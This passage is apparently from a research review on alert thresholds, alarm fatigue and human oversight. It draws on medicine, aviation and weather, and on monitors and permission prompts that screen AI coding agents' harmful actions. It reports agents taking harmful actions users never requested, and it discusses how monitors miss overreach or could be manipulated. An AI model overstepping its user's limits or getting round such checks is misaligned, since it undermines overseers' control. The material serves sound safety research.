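Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applies this to computer security. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two attempted intrusions that affect ten records each. If a detector catches all 20 of those and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 of the others, about two thirds of its alarms are true. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. The hit rate matters much less, since 58% of the first detector's alarms would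 still be true if it caught only 70% of the intrusion records.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in intrusion detection, because staff would soon ignore a detector if only 2% of its alarms were true. He believed staff would behave this way but didn't measure it. The low percentage alone doesn't justify ignoring the alarms. If he counts each intrusion once, there are about 100 false alarms and two true ones a day. Checking them all is worthwhile if stopping an intrusion saves more than the cost of 51 checks.

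People often neglect the base rate and confuse a detector's hit rate with the share of its alerts that are true. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that correctly classifies 95% of bags with a threat and 95% of bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of alarms are true. They add that, payoffs aside, the officer needs to check only 16 out of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. Because the officer doesn't know which 16 contain threats, checking that many at random would find only two or three of them. If missing a threat is far worse than a needless search, the officer should check all 100.

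### Three settings of one monitor

Suppose the designer in the harmful-action example can choose between three thresholds for the same monitor. At the middle threshold, it is the improved monitor from earlier, and at the strict one it has the same rates as the quiet monitor. The overseer holds every action that sets off the alert.

| Setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alerts per 1,000 actions | True alerts | Bits per action | Value per action |
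|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 4 | 3 in 4 | 0.021 | 0.296 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 54 | 1 in 12 | 0.017 | 0.396 |
| Loose | 99% | 30% | 303 | 1 in 61 | 0.008 | 0.192 |

The strict setting provides the most bits, but the middle setting is worth a third more than the strict one. The overseer only needs to know whether the probability of harm is above 1%, and an alert at the middle setting is enough to establish that.

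We can find the best setting by comparing the extra catches and extra needless holds from each change. Going from strict to middle catches 1.5 more harmful actions per 1,000 and holds 49 more safe ones, or about 33 needless holds per extra catch. Each catch saves 99 and each needless hold loses 1, so this change is worthwhile. Going from middle to loose adds about 550 needless holds per extra catch, which lose far more than the catch saves, so the middle setting is the best of the three.

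The best setting also depends on the base rate. The strict setting would be best if fewer than about 1 action in 600 were harmful, and the loose one if more than about 1 in 37 were. So a company whose agents become safer should make its monitor stricter, even if a harmful action does as much damage as before.

### When the overseer ignores some alerts

These values are for an overseer who acts on every alert. But when few warnings are true, operators often respond slowly or not at all, according to Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995).

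If the overseer heeds a random share of the alerts and allows the other flagged actions, the middle setting's value per action is 0.396 times the share heeded. The strict setting's value per action is 0.296 if the overseer heeds every alert. The strict setting is therefore better if the overseer would heed all of its alerts but less than about 75% of the middle setting's.

The gap could be much larger. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes a tendency for people to respond to alerts as often as the alerts are true. An overseer who did exactly this would heed 75% of strict alerts and 8% of middle ones. The strict setting would then be worth 0.222 per action and the middle one 0.033.

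Ignoring a middle alert is a mistake in this example, but a designer who expects that mistake should set a stricter threshold or have software hold flagged actions until someone reviews them.

The designer cannot use either bits or the value of information to choose a setting here, because the number of bits is the same whether or not anyone heeds the alert, and the value of information assumes the best possible response. But Horvitz and Barry's measure for displayed information includes the operator's actual response.

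Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an automated alarm and the person who responds to it as a single system. According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they showed that the pair may do better than the person alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is relatively low. The best threshold for an alarm working alone can therefore be wrong for the pair.

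### Alerts that state a likelihood

A designer can also use several thresholds at once. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which indicate how probable the danger is. The three settings above can be combined into one such alert:

| Message | Times per 1,000 actions | Probability of harm | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 75% | Hold |
| Amber | 50 | 3% | Hold |
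| Yellow | 249 | 0.2% | Allow |
| Silence | 697 | 0.007% | Allow |

This alert provides 0.027 bits per action, more than any of the three settings alone. But an ideal overseer would hold actions marked red or amber and allow the rest, as with the middle setting, so the alert's value is still 0.396.

The colours become useful if the overseer acts on only some alerts. If it holds every red action and half of the amber ones, or about 29 actions per 1,000, the alert is worth 0.346 per action. Holding the same number of actions, picked at random from the middle setting's alerts, would be worth only 0.21.

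They are also useful if the overseer has more than two options. Suppose a quick look loses 0.1 and finds the harm in 80% of harmful actions. The overseer should then hold red actions, take a quick look at amber and yellow ones, and allow the rest. Its losses would fall to about 78 per 1,000 actions, compared with 104 for the best of the three single-threshold alerts.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested graded alerts on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated and placed orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers for faults. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide, from the alert alone, whether to repair the container. Every version of the system gave 68 alerts, of which 43% were true. The simplest showed only red alarms. A second divided the alerts into red alarms (88% true) and yellow warnings (29%), and a third into red alarms (88%),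 amber warnings (50%) and yellow warnings (18%).

The students made fewer wrong decisions with each added colour. They made fewer needless repairs with the graded alerts but didn't miss significantly fewer faults. The payoffs may explain this, since a missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points. A student who wanted the highest score should have repaired a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. Someone who followed this rule would have made about 29 mistakes on the alerts in the simplest version and 17 in either of the others.

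So the third colour would not have helped a perfect student, but it helped real ones because they still made about as many repairs after warnings, and the containers they repaired were more likely to be faulty. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the students treated yellow warnings in this version almost as "all clear", so a single alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well.

The experiment doesn't show that graded alerts are safe when misses are much worse than false alarms. In the harmful-action example, 97% of amber alerts are false, but an overseer who learned to ignore them would lose a quarter of the alert's value. A designer could reduce this risk by using one colour for every action above the 1% threshold and varying its shade to show how likely harm is.

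Graded alerts may work best when people can check them. In a related experiment, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that participants performed best when they had graded alerts and could also look at the raw data.

A designer can also attach a number to a plain alert, but some numbers are easier to use than others. Du and colleagues had 60 people keep simulated drones on course while looking for threats in the drones' photographs, with help from an imperfect detector. They told one group what share of the detector's alerts were correct and what share of its silences were correct. They told a second group its overall accuracy, and a third the share of threats it flagged and the share of safe cases in which it stayed silent.

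With the more reliable of two detectors, the first two groups scored about 12.2 points out of 15 on average and the third scored 11.4. The third group spent more time checking photographs when the detector gave no alert, and so did worse at steering. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they found threats. Du and colleagues hadn't told anyone the base rate, which the third group needed to work out how much to trust an alert. The group might have done better with that figure.

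### Interruption and delay

An alert can be worth sending and still arrive at a bad moment. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed a way for software to decide when to interrupt someone about a new email. It should do so when this quantity is positive:

net value of an alert = expected loss avoided by reading the message now − expected cost of the interruption

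In the simplest version, the loss an alert avoids is the expected loss per minute of delay multiplied by the number of minutes before the person would have looked anyway. The software estimates urgency from features such as the sender and phrases like "as soon as possible". It uses the person's calendar, their keyboard and mouse activity, and the sound in the room to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be.

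For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is doing something that loses 2 per minute, and the overseer will next check on it in 30 minutes. An immediate alert avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 × 30 = 6. The interruption causes a loss of 10 if the overseer is concentrating and 1 if not. If there is a 60% chance that they are concentrating, the expected loss from interrupting is 6.4, so the alert should wait.

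The threshold therefore changes from moment to moment. In this example, the software should interrupt if the chance of trouble is above 10.7%. That threshold would fall to 1.7% if the software could detect that the overseer was not concentrating.

Several messages may together justify an interruption that none of them would justify alone. Horvitz and colleagues add up the value of the messages and subtract the cost of a single, somewhat more complicated alert. They note that this overstates the value if the messages are about the same thing.

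They had better evidence for the software's estimates of urgency than for the rest of the method. One of them rated the urgency of 200 emails, and those ratings correlated at 0.9 with the software's. They were still working out how to assess the harm from an interruption, and the version of the software that applied the full rule was a test bed.

The urgency of an alert also depends on whether the agent keeps running while the alert waits. If the software has paused the agent, a delay only leaves it idle, and the overseer can finish other work first. If the agent is still running, the harm may grow every minute, as it could during a Shuttle engine burn.

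## How people respond to alerts: evidence from medicine, aviation, weather and software agents

The best threshold for an alert depends on how often people heed it. Researchers have studied this for decades in laboratories, hospitals and air traffic control centres, and more recently among people who supervise AI agents. In some of these settings, but not all, people respond worse to true alerts when there are more false ones.

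### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance means not checking when it gives none. In the harmful-action example, the overseer complies by holding an action that sets off the alert, and relies on the monitor by allowing other actions without checking them.

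False alarms are a reason to comply less with alerts, since any given alert is less likely to be true, while misses are a reason to rely less on the absence of one as evidence that an action is safe. If a monitor never misses, the overseer can ignore every action that doesn't set it off, no matter how many false alarms it raises.

According to the "cry wolf" hypothesis, people who have heard many false alarms will respond late, or not at all, to a true one. Researchers can only test this by measuring responses to true alerts separately, because a low overall response rate may just mean that people are correctly ignoring alerts they can tell are false.

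People can also respond too much to alerts. In Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator that was informative for only some of them. The students partly adjusted to how informative it was, but kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled data from earlier experiments and found that, as expected, people comply with alerts more when a larger share of alerts is true, and rely on silence more when a larger share of silences is correct. They also cross-check a less accurate aid more often, looking at the evidence themselves before deciding. Cross-checking protects them against both false alerts and missed problems, but it takes time away from other work.

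### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that an aid must be correct in more than about 70% of cases to be better than no aid. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75% and warn that people may keep depending on a less accurate aid even when they would do better to ignore it. These percentages don't apply to rare dangers, where even a monitor that never sounds is almost always correct.

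Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with misses directly. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while also watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge moved out of its safe range, which counted as a system failure. One group had no help. The other three each heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the researchers told them which to expect.

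| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Missed failures | Students' detection score (d′) | Seconds to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

The detection score measures how well the students told failures from normal readings.

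The two faulty aids are each correct in 60% of trials, and each provides 0.11 bits per trial about whether the system has failed. Someone who couldn't see the gauge, and who lost the same amount from either kind of mistake, would do equally well with either aid. But the students did worse with the false alarms than with the misses, and worse than the students who had no aid.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of its true alerts, so ignoring alerts doesn't explain why they did worse. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to the true alerts, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group with the perfect aid, and Dixon and colleagues concluded that the slower students were double-checking the gauge. They still went along with 35% of the false alarms.

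False alarms also reduced the students' reliance, which Meyer's distinction gives no reason to expect. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But they tracked the target less accurately than the perfect-aid group even while the aid was silent, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. Misses reduced reliance too, but students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alerts as quickly as the perfect-aid group did.

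Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so come to distrust the aid in general. A simpler explanation is that the interruptions themselves may have hurt the false-alarm group's performance, since that group heard 72 alerts and the miss group heard 8. Each group had only eight students, and the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 80% of the trials where nothing was wrong.

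Other results are less clear. When Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots, those who got more false alerts complied less but did better at their other task.

### Air traffic controllers

Software alerts air traffic controllers when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts were a nuisance at the American centres that control aircraft between airports. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the safety alerts it examined, many of which were very brief.

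Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested whether false alerts led controllers to ignore true ones, known as the "cry wolf" effect. They used radar records of 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. In many cases, a controller had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found that aircraft came too close to each other no more often at centres with more false alerts.

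Unlike Dixon's students, controllers are trained to watch the radar themselves, so they can often tell at a glance whether an alert is true. The alert matters more when they can't easily see the problem. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers relied on the system more but complied with it less.

The result may not apply to systems with much higher rates of false alerts. Even at the worst of these centres, more than 40% of alerts were true, compared with about 8% for the improved monitor in the harmful-action example. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a system in West African airspace that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which 313 were false. The paper warns that controllers could come to ignore such alerts, including true ones.

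Like the controllers, a developer who watches an agent work on familiar code can easily check its alerts. A monitoring team that sees only the alerts can check them less easily, so it has more reason to worry about false alarms.

### Alarms and reminders in hospitals

Hospital monitors set off far more alerts than air traffic systems do. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They counted 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

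Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the abnormal heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. This figure covers six types of heart alarm that make up about 0.5% of the total, though people often quote it as if it covered all hospital alarms. General Electric, which made the monitors, funded the study, but Drew and colleagues say the company had no role in collecting or analysing the data.

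Many of the true alarms didn't require action either. The nurses confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but in 93% of these cases the rhythm stopped too soon to need treatment. An alarm like this gives accurate information without changing what a nurse should do.

The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. The evidence of harm comes mainly from individual cases. In one case, which the press reported in 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit could remember hearing. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue, in which so many alarms sound that staff become desensitised to them.

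There is more evidence on how doctors respond to software that warns them when two drugs may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%.

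An override is not necessarily a mistake. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may plan to watch for side effects. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a direct measure of fatigue or inattention. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, so the override rate alone is a very poor measure of how well doctors use the alerts.

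### Repetition, overload and habit

If clinicians tire of alerts, it may be because they are busy, because they get too many alerts, or because each alert loses its effect over time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. The records covered about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

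Each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was associated with a further 10% reduction. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. Busier clinicians, however, were no less likely to accept an alert.

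Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by following six new reminders from the day they appeared. Clinicians' acceptance didn't decline over time. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so clinicians may still habituate to some alerts.

Clinicians may have been right to ignore many of the repeats. If a doctor has already considered a reminder and decided against it, a second copy adds no information or value. There were too many alerts to review by hand, so the study doesn't show whether each response was appropriate. It also compared clinicians without changing what they saw, so unmeasured differences between their patients could explain part of the result.

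The drug alerts were too unpopular to reveal much. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for acceptance to fall.

### True alerts that did not help patients

Even an alert that clinicians heed may not help. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that software can detect from blood tests. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a 2021 review, describes the first randomised trial of alerts for it, in which doctors received alerts for 1,201 patients while another 1,192 patients received usual care. After a week, the two groups did not differ in a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death. The alerts also did not change how often doctors consulted a kidney specialist or prescribed drugs that can damage the kidneys.

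F. Perry Wilson, who led that trial, and his colleagues ran a larger one at six hospitals, and the BMJ published it in 2021. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the patients in the other group. At the two non-teaching hospitals, the death rate was 15.6% with the alert and 8.6% without it. A difference in two of six hospitals could be partly due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a true alert is harmless.

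The alert might have failed in these trials because doctors did too little in response. In a trial of 2,208 hospital patients, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*) gave doctors a set of recommended steps along with the alert. Doctors diagnosed kidney injury more often and intervened more, but the patients' kidneys recovered no better.

Pooled results are slightly more encouraging. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Patients whose doctors received alerts were no less likely to die, but their kidney injury was less likely to progress. They were also more likely to have dialysis.

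An alert can therefore be true, arrive in time and change what people do without making anyone better off. The available treatments may not help much, or doctors may have already noticed the patients who would benefit most. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* mentions a later analysis of the first trial that fits the second explanation. The patients likely to benefit most from alerts were those whose injury developed slowly, which may make it easier to overlook.

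Few researchers have measured whether drug-interaction alerts help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for studies from 1990 to 2024 that compared care with and without the alerts, and found only eight. A hospital that judges its alerts by how often doctors override them doesn't know whether patients would benefit if doctors complied more.

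### Tornadoes and icy roads

Most people can't check a tornado warning against their own radar, so the cry-wolf hypothesis is more plausible for tornado warnings than for air traffic control alerts. Simmons and Sutter tested it in 2009 using data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where this ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more than would otherwise be expected.

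This is some of the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect, since it concerns deaths rather than reaction times. However, Simmons and Sutter didn't observe who took shelter. They adjusted for other differences between areas, such as tornado strength, but areas with many false alarms could differ in ways they didn't measure.

They also estimated that missed tornadoes and false alarms had effects of about the same size. The weather service would therefore need better forecasts to save lives, since it couldn't expect to do so by issuing more or fewer warnings.

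LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment on the icy-road decision from the cost-loss model. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight temperature and decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A decision aid recommended when to salt, and its rate of false alarms differed between groups. People made worse decisions when the rate was very high or very low, but reducing it slightly did not significantly affect their decisions or how often they followed the advice.

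When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. If no ice forms, a participant who was told there was a 30% chance of ice has less reason to think the forecast was wrong than one who was only told to salt the roads. But the experiment was a game with small stakes, and people may not respond to a tornado probability in the same way.

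### Permission prompts for AI agents

AI coding agents can delete files, change databases and send data to other computers. Many ask for approval first. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests in 15 of 21 commercial agent systems as of April 2026. They note that a single task can trigger dozens of requests.

When a software agent asks for approval before every command, the appearance of a request provides zero bits of information about whether the command is harmful. The user can learn that only from the text of the command, so the protection depends on the user reading it every time.

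Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of actions in the harmful-action example.

To test whether people were paying attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that the tester should refuse. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic check, an AI model that decides whether to block an agent's action.

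The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automatic check stopped 937, or 89%:

| | Automatic check stopped it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

The testers' review would have caught only six commands that the automatic check missed. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

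Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The decline looks like alert fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when each tester saw the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who approved things quickly from the start.

The setting was artificial in other ways too. The testers worked in a project made for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they were professionals who knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

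Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the automatic check as the default on several of its plans. The gap is large enough that small flaws in the study's design are unlikely to explain all of it. But the comparison leaves out false alarms, and we can't judge either reviewer without them, because a check that blocked every command would also have stopped all the dangerous ones.

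For a rough comparison, we can borrow false alarm rates from elsewhere. Users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, and in Anthropic's earlier tests the automatic check blocked 0.4% of its employees' harmless actions. If we apply these rates and the study's 13.6% and 89% to the harmful-action example, the human review is worth about 0.037 per action and the automatic check about 0.437, out of a maximum of 0.495. The human review has negative net value if the burden of reading a prompt is more than about a twenty-seventh of the loss from a hold. These rates come from different people and different versions of the software, so only the large difference between the two values means much.

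The automatic check does less well on harder cases. Anthropic's earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic said then that the check did not replace careful human review of high-stakes work, and in August it still advised users to review important changes to live systems themselves. The study does not establish how many people can keep reviewing that carefully, especially after 50 prompts.

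Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't assigned to these modes at random and another AI model graded the harm.

A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. Designers of an approval system therefore can't assume that users will keep seeing the prompts.

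### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The same people who click through prompts may be able to review carefully when asked a different question.

The difference might arise because reviewing a plan is closer to making a real decision. The user knows what they want and can often think of another way to get it. Rejecting a plan wastes little, since the agent has not started the work, and usually leads to a better plan. By the time the agent asks to run a particular command, the user has already chosen the approach, and refusing will often just delay the task. In terms of decision value, a plan is much more likely to contain something that changes the user's best choice.

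But plans may need changing more often. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsuitable, users who paid equal attention to both would produce the figures Anthropic reports. Users also see far fewer plans than prompts, so they have less chance to tire of them. Plans are in plain language, while a shell command can be hard to understand even when read closely. People who ask for plans may also already be more careful than other users.

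The rejection rate doesn't show that users are good at spotting danger in plans. Someone might reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, then approve a revised version that deletes a database. Anthropic's study planted dangerous commands only in permission prompts. An experiment could test how well users spot danger in plans by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, keeping the wording and the number of earlier requests the same.

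### What to leave to the user

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only the user knows what they want. The automatic check's errors give this argument some support. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A short question about that step would establish whether they had, and the user could answer it without knowing much about security.

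Wang and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can manipulate an agent may be able to manipulate the AI model that checks it. Anthropic's check therefore reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it opens. This also made the check more accurate at catching agents that went too far. The full record contains at least as many bits about harm, but Anthropic thinks a shorter one is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the decision.

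An automatic check can also make the remaining prompts more worth reading. With the rates used above, it would flag about 8 of every 1,000 actions in the harmful-action example. If the software asked the user about only these, just over half of the prompts would concern a harmful action, compared with one in 200 when it asks about everything. The user would then rely on the check to be right about the other 992, and about one in 1,800 unflagged actions would be harmful.

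## Whether people use what AI advice and explanations tell them

The value of information is calculated for an ideal reader, so it is an upper limit for real people, who may get less out of a prompt even when they read it carefully. Researchers test how close people come to that limit by comparing the decisions people make with and without AI advice.

### What a report could add to a person's judgment

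Guo and colleagues treat a person's decisions as a report in their own right. They imagine an ideal reader who sees only those decisions, and then one who also sees a new signal:

complementary value of a signal = ideal reader's expected payoff with the person's decisions and the signal − ideal reader's expected payoff with the person's decisions alone

They call this the agent-complementary information value. It is a kind of marginal value that uses the person's decisions as a proxy for everything the person knows.

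Suppose a reviewer in the harmful-action example holds 50% of harmful actions and 2% of safe ones. The reviewer's decisions are then worth about 0.228 per action. The improved monitor, which catches 90% of harmful actions with 5% false alarms, is worth 0.396 by itself, but its complementary value is only 0.174 if its errors are independent of the reviewer's. A monitor that caught just 45% of harmful actions would have almost the same complementary value if the reviewer missed all the ones it caught.

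The method assumes that whatever a person knows shows up in their decisions. This isn't quite true when they have only two options. If a reviewer notices a warning sign but allows the action anyway, their decision doesn't show that they noticed it. The calculation would then count something the reviewer already knew as new information from a signal.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. They calculated the total value available from the AI's predictions, people's own judgments and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of this total, and unaided judgments about 15%. Judgments made after seeing the AI's predictions contained about 30%. Seeing the predictions helped, but people would have got more than twice as much of the value by copying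 them.

The same analysis can show what to point out to people. For example, taking account of a flickering face could have improved people's judgments more than the AI's predictions, so people were probably overlooking it.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses and then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers used two AI models, each with an average error of about 14%. One used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. The other used only facts participants could understand. The model with the disguised facts had about 76% more complementary value, measured by squared error. But participants' average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with that model and 6.0 with the other, so they used little of the extra information.

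Some participants also saw a list of how much each fact had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. With the better-informed model, this list didn't help. The error fell by 5.9 points with it and 6.0 without it. When the list also highlighted the facts on which the AI had the most to add to human judgment, the error fell by 6.9 points. Even with the highlighting, the error fell by only 5.3 points with the other model. Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because they designed the task so that one AI would know things people didn't.

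### A test for explanations

A program usually produces an explanation from the facts of a case and the AI's prediction. If the reader already has both, the explanation is a garbling of what they have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses Blackwell's theorem to prove that an ideal reader gains nothing from such an explanation. It can help a real reader only if they have missed something in the facts or the prediction.

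One proposed test of an explanation has three steps. Researchers first calculate how much an ideal reader could gain by using the facts of each case instead of always taking the same action. If that gain is very small, no explanation can help much. They then collect the decisions people make without the explanation and calculate how much of the possible gain those decisions miss. Finally, they give the explanation to a randomly chosen group of people and measure whether it improves their decisions.

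The test helps explain some mixed results. In an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, so they had plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted.

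In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and none raised accuracy by more than about one point. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method would have predicted this before anyone ran the study. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall.

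They also tried the test on an auditing task. The auditor had to tell whether a model's training data included toxic comments, using features that a tool had extracted from the model's internal activity. An ideal reader gained almost nothing from seeing more than three features. The actual auditor kept improving up to five, the most it saw, but its accuracy was then only 4 points higher than with no features. The redundant features may have made the evidence easier to use. However, the auditor was a language model standing in for a person, so human auditors might respond differently.

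### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect, the double counting described earlier, can make AI advice harmful, and Amin and colleagues calculate by how much. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For someone who treats the two estimates as independent,

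expected squared error = 1 ÷ T + (2 × overlap × AI's evidence) ÷ T²

Here an amount of evidence is its precision, or one divided by its variance, and T adds up the precision of the prior, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. Suppose the prior and the person's evidence each count as 1, and two thirds of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. The expected squared errors are:

| AI's evidence, compared with the person's | Person alone | AI alone | Ideal reader of both | Person who counts the overlap twice |
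|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| The same amount | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| One and a half times as much | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Advice from the weakest AI would help an ideal reader slightly, but it makes the person's estimates worse. When the AI knows as much as the person, the two together make better estimates than either does alone. Advice from the strongest AI also improves the person's estimates, but the person would do better still to adopt the AI's estimate unchanged.

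In this model, AI advice can make a person's estimates worse only if more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with theirs. Improving the AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, because new evidence from the same sources will overlap with the person's about as much as the old evidence did. Amin and colleagues have not yet measured the overlap in any real task, so they can't use the model to estimate how common the harmful cases are.

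In a 2023 experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and others, AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some cases. The radiologists had their own evidence and combined it imperfectly with the AI's predictions.

### Giving the AI too little weight

People can also make too little use of AI advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false. They saw an AI's probability that each statement was true and could also search the web. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI.

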